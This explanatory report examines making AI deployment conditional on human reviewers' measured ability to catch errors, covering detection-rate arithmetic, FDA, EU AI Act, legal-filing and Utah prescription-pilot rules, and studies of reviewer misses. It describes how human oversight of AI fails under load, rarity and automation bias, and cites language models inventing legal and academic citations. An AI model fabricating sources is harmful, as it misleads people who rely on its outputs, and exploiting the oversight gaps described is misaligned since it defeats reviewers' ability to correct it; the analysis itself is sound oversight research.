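# Making AI deployment depend on whether people can check its outputs

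## What does it mean to deploy AI only where people can check its work?

Under a verifiability threshold, an organisation may give an AI system a task only if reviewers have shown that they catch enough of the system's errors in the time they have. A reviewer is anyone who must accept, correct or reject an output, before or after it takes effect, such as a lawyer who signs a brief drafted by a language model or an engineer who approves a change written by a coding agent. The organisation must measure what these reviewers catch, as well as appoint them, before it may use the system for the task.

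Much AI regulation relies on human review without any such measurement. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, for example, requires that people oversee high-risk systems. Naito (2026) observes in *Flow-by-Flow* that such provisions presuppose that reviewers can scrutinise whatever they approve, however much of it arrives. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that the mere presence of overseers may create an illusion of control.

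### Accuracy, results and checkability

Organisations more often use two other conditions for deployment. One is a minimum accuracy on tests, such as getting 95% of trial cases right. The other is proven good results in use, such as fewer missed tumours or fewer defective parts, whether or not anyone could judge the individual outputs. Unlike these conditions, a verifiability threshold also depends on the people who review the system's outputs, so the same software could pass in one hospital and fail in another with half the staff.

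Accuracy and checkability do come apart in practice. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records. A typical question was whether an intensive-care patient had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and stated how confident it was, and a rule then decided which verdicts went to a clinician. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%, which on a leaderboard is a tie. To bring the combined work of system and clinician up to 76%, however, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. What matters for review is how well an organisation can pick out the wrong answers, and a test score carries no information about that. (A target of 76% is far below what most hospitals would want, so the figures illustrate the gap and don't show that either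 system is fit for use.)

Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, found something similar in document work of the kind that financial firms do every day. Of 72 combinations of task, model and set-up, 57 passed a demonstration, which required one fully correct run on one case. Only 32 passed a stricter bar: 99% accuracy across all cases and repeats, the same answer each time, citations that exist in the source, and stated confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones. Of the 25 that passed the demonstration but not the stricter bar, 22 failed at least partly on accuracy, which is still the main obstacle. The other three were accurate enough but failed on other requirements. Ahuja acknowledges that the bar is one practitioner's view of what a regulated firm needs. The study also tested properties that help a reviewer, but did not test any reviewers.

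A condition based on quality can also depend on human judgement before deployment. In *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026), experts grade a sample of a system's answers before it is deployed, and their grades determine which later answers may be sent without anyone reading them. The experts still have to be able to tell good answers from bad ones, but only in the sample and without the pressure of a daily workload.

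### Checkable in principle, checked in practice

An output is checkable in principle if a competent person with the sources and unlimited time could establish whether it is right. Legal citations are among the easiest outputs to check, because a person only has to find out whether the case exists. Yet in Georgia, neither the lawyer who submitted a filing nor the trial court caught that it cited cases that did not exist. The court relied on those cases in an order, which an appeals court vacated in 2025. Naito, who recounts the episode, also cites a finding that about one in twenty papers accepted through peer review at two leading computer-science conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that were probably invented. Someone could have found these errors by looking up each reference, but evidently no one did.

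So the threshold has to depend on what the available reviewers actually catch at the volume and speed of real work. A record of approvals is poor evidence of this. In software, reviewers usually see a "diff", which shows the lines a change adds or removes, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a diff that is easy to approve can look much like one that somebody has verified. The same work says that a process can include a person and still fail because the person sees too little, arrives too late, has no practical way to check, or lacks the authority to stop anything.

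Other errors are worse because they leave no trace in the output. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on AI in legal work, separates errors of commission, such as a misquoted source, from errors of omission, such as a controlling precedent missing from the draft. A reviewer can check a quotation against the record but can find a missing precedent only by redoing the research. An organisation that cares about omissions must either set aside reviewer time for repeating the work or accept that its reviewers will miss most of them.

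### The two conditions

Stating the threshold exactly requires a few quantities. The error rate, p, is the share of outputs that contain an error of a stated severity before review. The definition includes severity because a misplaced comma should not count the same as a wrong drug dose. The detection rate, d, which statisticians call sensitivity, is the share of faulty outputs that a reviewer flags. An escaped error is one that remains after review. The false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that a reviewer flags, or one minus specificity.

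V is the number of outputs that need review in a period, and L is the reviewer time each one takes at the required depth. Their product is the review load. Review capacity, C, is the reviewer time available in the same period at that depth. Naito includes in L the time to read a passage, work out what kind of statement it is (a reported fact, an inference, an opinion), judge it by the standard for that kind, and then act on the judgement, for instance by drafting a reasoned rejection.

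A system meets the verifiability threshold for a task when both of these hold:

p(1 − d) ≤ r

V × L ≤ C

Here r is the tolerated rate of escaped errors, which the organisation sets according to the harm an error would do. The upper line is the error condition and the lower line is the capacity condition.

The detection rate, d, and reviewers' capacity have to be considered together because d depends on time. Reviewers' performance in a quiet trial, with twenty minutes for each document, is a poor guide to how well they will do with four minutes each. Naito cites some evidence from research on patent examiners. Examiners whose promotions cut their hours for each application searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less valid on average. When load exceeds capacity, reviewers either leave some outputs unread or read each one less carefully, and d falls in both cases. How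 fast it falls is unknown. Naito calls the capacity inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis, and an institution would have to use its own records to find the load at which its reviewers start to miss too much.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs a week, 5% of them are faulty, and reviewers catch 60% of the faulty ones. Then 50 outputs are faulty, reviewers catch 30, and 20 escape. The escape rate is 0.05 × (1 − 0.6), or 2% of all outputs.

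The organisation sees only the 30 errors its reviewers catch. If the reviewers grow tired and d drops to 30%, the log will show 15 errors instead of 30, and a manager might conclude that the system has improved even though 35 errors a week are now getting through.

Now let the organisation decide that it can tolerate 5 escaped errors a week, so that r is 0.5%. Rearranging the error condition gives the detection rate it needs, d ≥ 1 − r/p:

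| Error rate (p) | Faulty outputs per 1,000 | Detection rate needed for 5 escapes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 95% |
| 5% | 50 | 90% |
| 2.5% | 25 | 80% |
| 1% | 10 | 50% |
| 0.5% | 5 | 0% |

To reduce the escape rate from 2% to 0.5%, reviewers would have to catch 90% of faulty outputs instead of 60%, or the system's error rate would have to fall from 5% to 1.25%. Both could also improve part of the way, to an error rate of 2.5% and a detection rate of 80%. Cutting the volume to 250 outputs a week would also reduce the number of escaped errors to 5, but the escape rate would stay at 2%, so the deployment would still fail the error condition. If the original volume doubled and the escape rate stayed at 0.5%, ten errors a week would escape and the deployment would still satisfy the rule.

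As the bottom row of the table shows, once p is as low as r, the error condition holds even if nobody reviews anything. The threshold is then just an accuracy requirement. That may be acceptable, but the organisation must then know p, which again requires somebody who can recognise an error.

The capacity condition makes it hard to raise the share of errors caught from 60% to 90%. If each output takes 6 minutes to read, 1,000 outputs a week take 100 hours. Reviewers also raise false alarms. If they wrongly flag 10% of the 950 sound outputs, they add 95 false flags to the 30 real ones, and at 15 minutes per flag, resolving them all takes about 31 more hours. A team of five, each with 25 hours a week for reviewing, has 125 hours but needs 131, so it fails the condition even at 60%.

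If reaching 90% takes 12 minutes for each reading, the load rises to about 235 hours. The organisation then needs ten reviewers, or it must limit the system to roughly 530 outputs a week. If it does neither, and the team reads only a random 600 of the 1,000 outputs at its old standard, the detection rate for the whole week would be 36%, and 32 errors would escape. False alarms also matter because a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect detection rate. The only drawbacks of that strategy are the time and good work lost to needless rejections, so L has to include the losses from flags.

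### Why checking differs from producing

Karen Feigh's (2026) article for The Conversation, *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden*, gives reasons to doubt that L can be estimated as a fraction of the time the work would have taken by hand. Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech who studies how people work with automated decision aids, regards verification as a different task from creation, with its own difficulties.

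People who write a report generally know when it is finished, or at least good enough, but people who check one have no obvious point at which to stop, because they don't know whether it contains an error, where it might be or what it might look like. If they find nothing after ten minutes, the report may be sound or the mistake may be well hidden. Feigh compares this to airport security, where screeners miss unusual threats more often than common ones because it is easy to conclude that a rare threat isn't there. If the comparison holds, a more accurate system could lower its reviewers' d, and the gain from a smaller p would be less than the table above suggests.

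Checking also takes time and motivation. When someone finds an error, they have to correct it and recheck the work, and Feigh cites research in which people were less likely to fix a mistake the more work the repair required. An error may therefore reach the final product even after someone detects it. Motivation is hard to sustain because an afternoon of checking may establish only that nothing was wrong, and people gradually become less vigilant when the system usually performs well. The burden is heaviest when AI helps someone produce work they are not able to evaluate.

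Feigh cautions that the studies do not establish a universal "tax" on using AI. Their narrower implication for the threshold is that reviewers cannot report their own detection rate, because they do not know which errors they missed. Someone else has to measure it, for instance by placing known errors among the real outputs and counting how many the reviewers find.

### Where the idea comes from

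The underlying worry is older than modern AI. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves people to watch a machine that usually works and step in when it fails in an unfamiliar way, which are the tasks that suit them least. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) added the demand that an institution prove its human oversight works before adopting a system.

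Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of algorithms in government, and argued that all of them rest on an unexamined assumption that people are able to do the overseeing. The evidence suggested otherwise. People tend to accept a machine's suggestion without enough independent checking, which is called automation bias, and judging whether a prediction deserves trust can be harder than making the prediction oneself. In *Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*, Noor Hindi (2025) reports Green's remark that overseers also often have many cases to get through on a tight schedule.

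Green argued that this failure leads to another when the law treats oversight as a safeguard. An agency can justify adopting a faulty or controversial algorithm by saying that a human makes the final decision, and when the algorithm does harm, the vendor and the agency can blame that human.

Green proposes moving the burden from the individual overseer to the institution, in two stages. The agency must first justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and must support any human oversight it proposes with empirical evidence. The public then reviews that justification through a democratic process, and the agency may adopt the algorithm only after approval. Missing evidence therefore counts against adoption, whereas the policies Green criticised let an agency adopt an algorithm first and assume that its staff could oversee it.

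A verifiability threshold puts numbers on Green's demand for evidence but leaves out the rest of Green's procedure, so a system could satisfy both inequalities and still be one that a government should not use. The numbers also fit some tasks better than others. Reviewers usually have something to check a drafted brief or a summary of a patient's record against, but many government algorithms produce risk scores, such as the chance that a defendant will reoffend, which no reviewer can verify on the day of the decision.

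Green's procedure and the threshold are also open to the objection that people make mistakes without AI. An agency that rejects a system because its reviewers miss some errors may be keeping a process that lets through more. To account for this, an organisation could measure how many errors of the same severity its staff leave in unaided work and set r no stricter than that, unless it has reason to hold the machine to a higher standard.

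## Which laws and programmes already set such a condition?

Four existing rules make the use of AI depend, in some way, on whether a person can check its output. They cover hospital software in the United States, high-risk AI in the EU, lawyers' court filings, and a Utah pilot in which an AI system renews prescriptions. None of them specifies what share of errors a reviewer must catch. They differ in what happens when nobody can check the output. For example, hospital software becomes a regulated medical device, while a lawyer may be fined if someone later finds a mistake.

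### Hospital software in the United States

Hospitals use software that suggests diagnoses, warns of drug interactions or ranks treatments for a patient, which the industry calls clinical decision support. In 2016 Congress exempted some of it from the rules for medical devices, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the exemption. A product qualifies only if it meets four criteria:

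1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a CT scan or a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or published guidelines.
3. It supports or offers recommendations to a health professional, without replacing that person's judgement.
4. Its maker intends the professional to be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, instead of relying mainly on the software.

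The fourth criterion requires that people be able to check the software's output. The FDA recommends that developers meet it by explaining in plain language what inputs the software needs, how they built and validated it, and whose data they used. The software should also flag anything missing or unexpected in the patient's data. The agency warns against information overload and advises developers to put the facts that matter most to the decision first. Officials confirmed at a town hall in March, recorded in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), that products built on language models can also qualify.

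Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion. The FDA reasons that a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation, and that automation bias increases when there is no time to consider other information. So a program can avoid regulation if it predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble or recommends a course of care for chronic back pain, but not if it predicts a heart event in the next 24 hours or recommends care for back pain after an accident.

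The FDA considered urgency under the third criterion until January 2026. The law firm Covington writes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that moving it leaves the agency's overall approach unchanged, and that the FDA still has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical. An official said at the town hall that software predicting harm within 24 hours does not always fail the criteria.

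Another change in January makes the fourth criterion more important. Software that offers one specific recommendation instead of a list of options fails the third criterion, but the FDA now chooses not to enforce the device rules against it if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the product meets the other criteria. A clinician may therefore see a single answer without alternatives and have to judge it from the accompanying explanation.

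A product that fails any of the criteria can still reach hospitals, but it counts as a device, and its maker may have to show the FDA that it is safe and effective before selling it. The FDA thus leaves the judgement to clinicians when they can check the software, and can require evidence about the software itself when they can't. A strict verifiability threshold would bar software whose outputs people can't check, even if its maker could show that it was safe and effective.

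The weak point of the fourth criterion is the word "intended". The FDA looks at what the developer designed the software to enable and how the label describes it. In one of the guidance's examples of software that qualifies, the clinician "is expected to have sufficient time and training" to understand the guidelines behind a recommendation, but nobody has to show that clinicians have the time. Patient volume is not part of the test, even though a doctor who sees forty patients in a day may be as rushed with a non-urgent recommendation as with an urgent one.

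The FDA also doesn't measure how many bad recommendations clinicians catch. Under its guidance, developers may "in some cases" need usability testing to find out whether they meet the fourth criterion. An official at the town hall, asked what kind of testing would be enough, said the agency had no specific recommendations but may ask for test results if it doubts that a product qualifies.

In October 2026, groups representing healthcare providers lobbied the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of medical devices that use generative AI. They argued that the makers are best equipped to evaluate these tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Their argument concerns products that are already devices, but it also casts doubt on the exemption's assumption that a clinician with a good explanation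 can do the evaluation.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's rule works through design. Article 14 applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether someone should get a loan. The company that develops such a system must build it so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions
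- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its outputs correctly
- decide not to use it, or override what it produces
- stop it safely

Article 26 then requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act names automation bias, which is unusual for a statute, but it requires only that overseers be able to stay aware of it. A company could meet that requirement with an on-screen warning and a training course, and its overseers might still approve almost everything. Article 14 does not address the empirical question of whether awareness helps overseers detect more errors.

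The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it, although EU or national law can lift this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each person caught 60% of false matches and their mistakes were unrelated, 16% of false matches would get past both, compared with 40% for one person. Their mistakes may well be related, because both people are looking at the same two faces and know that the machine has declared a match. The Act does not require anyone to find out how well the two people detect false matches.

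For most high-risk uses, the developer assesses its own compliance before the system goes on sale, when it may not know how many cases each overseer will have to handle. A system that does not comply cannot go on the EU market, and breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 15 of the Act requires the developer to declare how accurate the system is, but the Act does not require it to declare what share of the system's errors overseers catch.

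None of this is in force yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that took effect in July postponed them. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit, the new date is 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in products covered by EU product-safety law, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028. Article 14 is postponed too, since *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, the law firm Kennedys' analysis of the proposal, lists human oversight among the postponed duties.

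### Lawyers and their filings

Lawyers had a duty to check their court filings long before AI. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who submits a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in law and that its factual claims are supported by evidence or are likely to be, no matter who or what wrote the draft. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented and then stood by the brief when the court asked questions.

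The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), which is advisory, says that how much checking is enough depends on the tool and the task. For example, it says a lawyer who uses an AI tool to summarise a large set of long contracts need not read every contract if they have already tested the tool on a smaller set, compared its summaries with the documents by hand, and found them accurate. A lawyer may therefore rely on evidence about the tool's error rate instead of reviewing each output. The opinion gives no sample size or pass mark, and the lawyer who runs the test saves time if the tool passes.

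Law firm partners must also make reasonable efforts to see that the people they supervise follow the professional rules. The opinion takes this to include clear policies on AI and training in its use. Neither involves measuring which errors the firm's reviewers catch.

No authority tests a lawyer's ability to verify AI work before the lawyer relies on it. Errors come to light later, if an opponent or a judge happens to look up the citations, and in the Georgia case the trial court didn't. This has some advantages over advance approval, since it costs the state little and the penalty falls on a person who could have prevented the error. But only errors that somebody finds can be penalised, so lawyers who fear sanctions may look up every citation while doing little to find precedents the AI left out.

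### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah has gone furthest towards making an AI system's independence depend on review. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws technically do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived the requirements for the company Doctronic, and the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

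The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Despite the word "Draft" in the title, the parties signed it in October 2025. A patient proves their identity and photographs a pill bottle or an old label. The system looks for a more recent prescription in a national database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and blood tests. It either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It may not start new treatments, change existing ones or handle controlled substances, but the approved list includes drugs that need care, such as blood thinners and a medicine for irregular heartbeat.

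Physicians withdraw in three phases:

| Phase | Cases | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every renewal decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

Accounts of these numbers differ. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes the 250 as requests within each group of medicines, and says the system works on its own after the second phase unless its own rules call for a clinician. The signed agreement counts patients across the whole system, not by medicine, and requires monthly sampling in the third phase. (The state can amend the terms in writing, so the count may have changed since.) Because the list has about 190 medicines, a total of 250 patients could leave the first phase with only one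 or two reviewed renewals of a typical drug and none of some. Even if all 250 renewals were faultless, the true rate of harmful errors could still be about one in a hundred.

By the third phase, little of the verifiability condition remains. Physicians review at most 10% of renewals, so they can catch at most 10% of the faulty ones, and only after the pharmacy has received them. Pharmacists can still refer any renewal to a physician, and a language model reviews every patient conversation, but the main protection is the system's own accuracy.

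Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety to move from one phase to the next. In the first phase, the company must measure how many requests the AI approves, how often physicians agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy, but the agreement sets no required score for any of these. The agreement lapses if the company fails to meet its obligations and can't produce an adequate plan to fix the failure. The state can also end it at any time without giving a reason.

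### The medical board's objection

The state's medical board learned of the pilot only after it went live. In a letter dated 20 April 2026 and signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It argued that every refill requires a new clinical decision, because the dose may need changing or a new drug may interact with the old one. It also argued that patients who keep refilling without assessment can stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

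The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and the pilot was still in its first phase. They wrote that the programme was "already operating safely at the standard of care" because a physician reviewed every refill. They invited the board to look at the data with them as it came in.

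That reply assumes that physicians catch the system's errors, which a verifiability threshold would require the state to show. One reason for doubt is that a *JAMA Internal Medicine* article cited by Nonalgorithmic found nothing in the public materials to show that the system has access to a patient's laboratory results or physician's notes. If the reviewing physician has only the information that the AI collected, both will miss a worrying blood test that the patient forgot to mention.

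The fair comparison, though, is with ordinary renewals. Doctronic's proposal claims that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the state should make access to health records a condition of the pilot, and it too weighs the benefits against the information prescribers across the country routinely have. Knowing how often ordinary renewals go wrong would help to decide whether the board or the state has the better case.

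### The first results

In Doctronic's first results, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first physician to review a case agreed with the AI 91% of the time, and agreement rose to 97% after a second physician's review. The state's April reply mentions further review only for cases in which the physician and the AI disagreed. If the second physician saw only those cases, the agreement rate could not have fallen. The second physician would have sided with the AI in about two thirds of them, and nobody would have rechecked the other 91% for errors the first physician might have missed.

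About three months after launch, Utah reported on its page about the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated its system's disagreements with physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at most. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

In October, the public radio station KUER and the Utah Investigative Journalism Project published less favourable figures, which the company had given the state. According to Nonalgorithmic, patients made 2,317 refill requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, about a quarter. The 72% must therefore refer to a narrower set of cases, probably those that reached a recommendation. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both physicians disagreed with the AI and there was a safety concern. If physicians reviewed all the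 completed renewals, that would be a little over 2%.

Doctronic produced its agreement figures itself, and the state is only now reviewing them, with help from ten volunteer clinicians. The pilot was in its first phase in April. By September the AI had completed enough renewals to have passed 250 patients, but the second phase also depends on whether the state judges the pilot safe, so it may not have begun.

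Utah extended the approach in October by approving three more pilots, which could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*. The pilots will have outside evaluators, according to Stevens (2026) in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*.

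### Which of these rules measure reviewers?

The FDA, the EU and the legal profession all presume that reviewers can do their job under the right conditions. The FDA relies on giving clinicians an explanation, the EU on giving overseers a well-designed system, and the legal profession on threatening lawyers with sanctions. Only Utah collects data on what reviewers decide, but it collects agreement rates, which don't measure how many errors reviewers catch.

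A physician disagrees with the AI either on catching a real error or on raising a false alarm. With p for the error rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false alarm rate, the share of disagreements is

p × d + (1 − p) × f

Very different situations can therefore produce the same 91% agreement, as these invented cases show:

| Error rate (p) | Detection rate (d) | False alarm rate (f) | Agreement | Escaped errors per 1,000 |
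|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 9% | 91% | 0 |
| 10% | 90% | 0% | 91% | 10 |
| 5% | 60% | 6.3% | 91% | 20 |
| 30% | 30% | 0% | 91% | 210 |

The first row describes a perfect system with fussy reviewers, and the last row describes a poor system with inattentive ones. A physician who approved everything unread would produce 100% agreement. If Utah treats high agreement as evidence of safety, careless review could lead the state to reduce review sooner. The state would have to test the physicians on cases with known errors to tell these situations apart.

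## How many errors do expert reviewers catch?

Editors at medical journals have put known errors into research papers, sent the papers to their usual reviewers, and counted how many of the errors the reviewers reported. Utah has not run this kind of test. The journals' reviewers did not see a machine's assessment of the papers, so the results give a baseline for how many errors experts catch unaided.

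### Journal reviewers and planted errors

*Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (1998) describes a randomised trial with 420 reviewers at a general medical journal. The researchers inserted eight errors into a paper that the journal had already accepted. The 221 reviewers who sent back reports commented on an average of two errors. A few found four or five, and many found none. It made no difference whether reviewers knew who wrote the paper or had to sign their reports.

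*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) analysed a larger trial at the *BMJ*, in which 607 reviewers were sent the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or between 29% and 33%. Training some of the reviewers after the first paper helped only slightly. Lack of time does not obviously explain the missed errors. According to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a meta-analysis that includes this trial, reviewers spent an average of 109 minutes on a paper without training and 117 minutes with it.

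Reviewers caught some types of error much more often than others. Among those who recommended rejecting a paper, more than 60% noticed that its method of assigning patients to treatments was biased. They noticed problems with the context of the study much less often.

These figures are the share of errors caught, whereas the detection rate in a verifiability threshold is the share of faulty outputs caught. A reviewer with a 29% chance of noticing each major error would notice at least one of nine about 95% of the time, if the chances were independent, and one may be enough to reject the paper. A reviewer who has found a fatal flaw has little reason to list the others, so the trials may understate what people noticed. But when an AI output has a single serious error, its reviewer has only one chance to detect that the output is faulty.

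Newer evidence doesn't suggest that reviewers have improved. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which peer reviewers found only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in real reports of randomised trials, which had no planted errors.

### Invented references at AI conferences

Since 2025, peer reviewers have also had to deal with references that a language model probably made up. GPTZero used its software to scan 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a major AI conference, for citations the software could not trace, and its staff then checked those it flagged. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that the staff confirmed 100 invented citations in 53 papers, each of which had been read by three to five expert reviewers.

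That is about 1% of the papers, well below the 5% that Naito cites for NeurIPS and a security conference together. The counts presumably use different standards of proof for calling a reference invented, so the true rate is uncertain.

Invented references seem to be getting more common. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined every paper from three leading conferences on language processing in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 papers had at least one invented reference, and half of those came from the most recent conference, EMNLP 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings of a computing education conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. One of its examples gives a real paper's title and venue but the wrong authors, all prominent in the field. A reviewer who searched for the title would have found a real paper and might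 not have checked further.

We can't calculate a detection rate from these counts because they cover only the invented references that got through review. Nobody recorded the number that reviewers caught in papers they rejected or sent back for correction.

### Lawyers searching for documents

In a large lawsuit, each side may have to find every document that bears on a question among hundreds of thousands of pages. Blair and Maron's *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (1985) tested how well two lawyers and two paralegals did this with just under 40,000 documents from a real case. The lawyers said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents for each question. The paralegals kept revising their keyword searches until the lawyer who had asked the question stated in writing that the results were good enough.

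The searches found 20% of the relevant documents on average, ranging from 3% to 79%. Blair and Maron worked this out by mixing in samples of documents that the searches had not retrieved and asking the lawyers to judge them without knowing where they came from.

The study tests people's choice of search terms as much as their judgement, so the 20% figure is weak evidence about reviewers who read every page. The lawyers' misplaced confidence is more relevant to reviewing AI work. About 79% of the documents they received were relevant, so the results looked good, and they could not see what was missing.

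Reviewers who do read each document perform better, but their results vary. In 2009 the Text Retrieval Conference, a series of evaluations organised by the US standards institute NIST, set up a mock lawsuit using real emails from the energy company Enron. Law students read samples of the emails for two topics and found 76% and 80% of the relevant ones. Lawyers working for professional document-review firms covered three other topics and found 79%, 37% and 25%. A senior lawyer had the final say on what was relevant. The samples contained a higher proportion of relevant emails than the full collection did, which may have made the relevant ones easier to find.

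### When experts disagree about what an error is

Measuring a detection rate requires someone to decide which outputs are faulty. If the errors are planted, the person who planted them knows which outputs contain them. In real work, another expert usually has to judge, and experts often disagree.

Herbert Roitblat, Anne Kershaw and Patrick Oot had two teams of professional reviewers read the same 5,000 documents from a merger investigation. Of the documents that at least one team marked as relevant, both teams marked only 28%. A senior lawyer then settled the disagreements, and by that standard one team had found 77% of the relevant documents and the other 84%. If the relevant documents are instead taken to be those the company originally gave the government, the same reviews found only 49% and 53%.

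Experts who assess AI work disagree too. In *GDPval*, an OpenAI study, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals from 44 occupations to compare unlabelled work by AI systems and by human experts. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. A grader's score was 1 for preferring the AI's work, 0 for preferring the human's and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement, defined as one minus the gap between two graders' scores, averaged 71%. Two graders who picked winners by coin toss would average 50%.

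Some of this disagreement reflects taste, because graders also considered style and formatting, so experts may agree more often about clear errors. But agreement was highest for the weakest systems, whose work was easiest to tell apart from a professional's. The systems in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, are now more than a year old, and graders may well agree less about the work of current systems.

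Disagreement puts a ceiling on any detection rate that relies on a single expert's verdicts. Suppose two experts must each say whether an output is faulty, each is right with probability a, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

a² + (1 − a)²

If two equally accurate experts make independent errors on yes-or-no judgments and agree 71% of the time, each is right about 82% of the time. A flawless reviewer marked against either expert would therefore appear to be right only about 82% of the time.

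The distortion is much worse when errors are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are faulty, and the expert who sets the standard correctly judges 82% of the faulty outputs and 82% of the sound ones. The expert will mark 41 faulty outputs and 171 sound ones as faulty, for a total of 212. A flawless reviewer will flag all 50 faulty outputs, but only 41 of them are among the expert's 212, so the reviewer's measured detection rate will be 19% instead of 100%. The measured rate can also be too high if a reviewer shares the expert's misconceptions.

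An organisation can reduce the problem by having a panel settle disputed cases. It can avoid the problem by planting errors, although these may be easier or harder to find than real ones.

Most misses, however, aren't matters of reasonable disagreement. A later analysis of the Enron exercise examined 211 relevant emails that the professional reviewers had missed on two topics. It found that 65% were relevant on any reasonable reading, another 31% were clearly relevant under the written guidelines, and only 4% were debatable. One reviewer looking for evidence of document destruction missed an email whose sender planned to be shredding until 11am.

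### The rarer the error, the more people miss

Feigh's point about airport screeners, that they miss rare threats more often than common ones, applies to other searches too, and psychologists call it the prevalence effect. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered images, much as airport staff search X-rays of bags, and varied how often a target appeared. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* gives the miss rates, from which the numbers per 1,000 images follow:

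| Images with a target | Share of targets missed | Targets per 1,000 images | Missed per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 500 | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 100 | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 10 | 3 |

Professionals also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 100 mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists at a hospital. They spread the cases over nine months, so that only about 1% of the scans the radiologists read showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the 50 cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in one sitting, where half the scans showed cancer, and missed 12%.

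The researchers compared a clinic with a laboratory, so something other than rarity could explain part of the gap. Lack of motivation is an unlikely cause, because the radiologists did worse in the setting where they believed real patients were at stake. They had some help in the form of marks on the scans from an older kind of detection software. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports similar effects among specialists who read cervical cancer tests and among newly trained airport screeners.

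People who rarely find anything miss more partly because they demand stronger evidence before they flag something, so their false alarms tend to fall as their misses rise. They also stop searching sooner. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites eye-tracking research in which radiologists never looked directly at the area around the cancer in more than a third of their misses.

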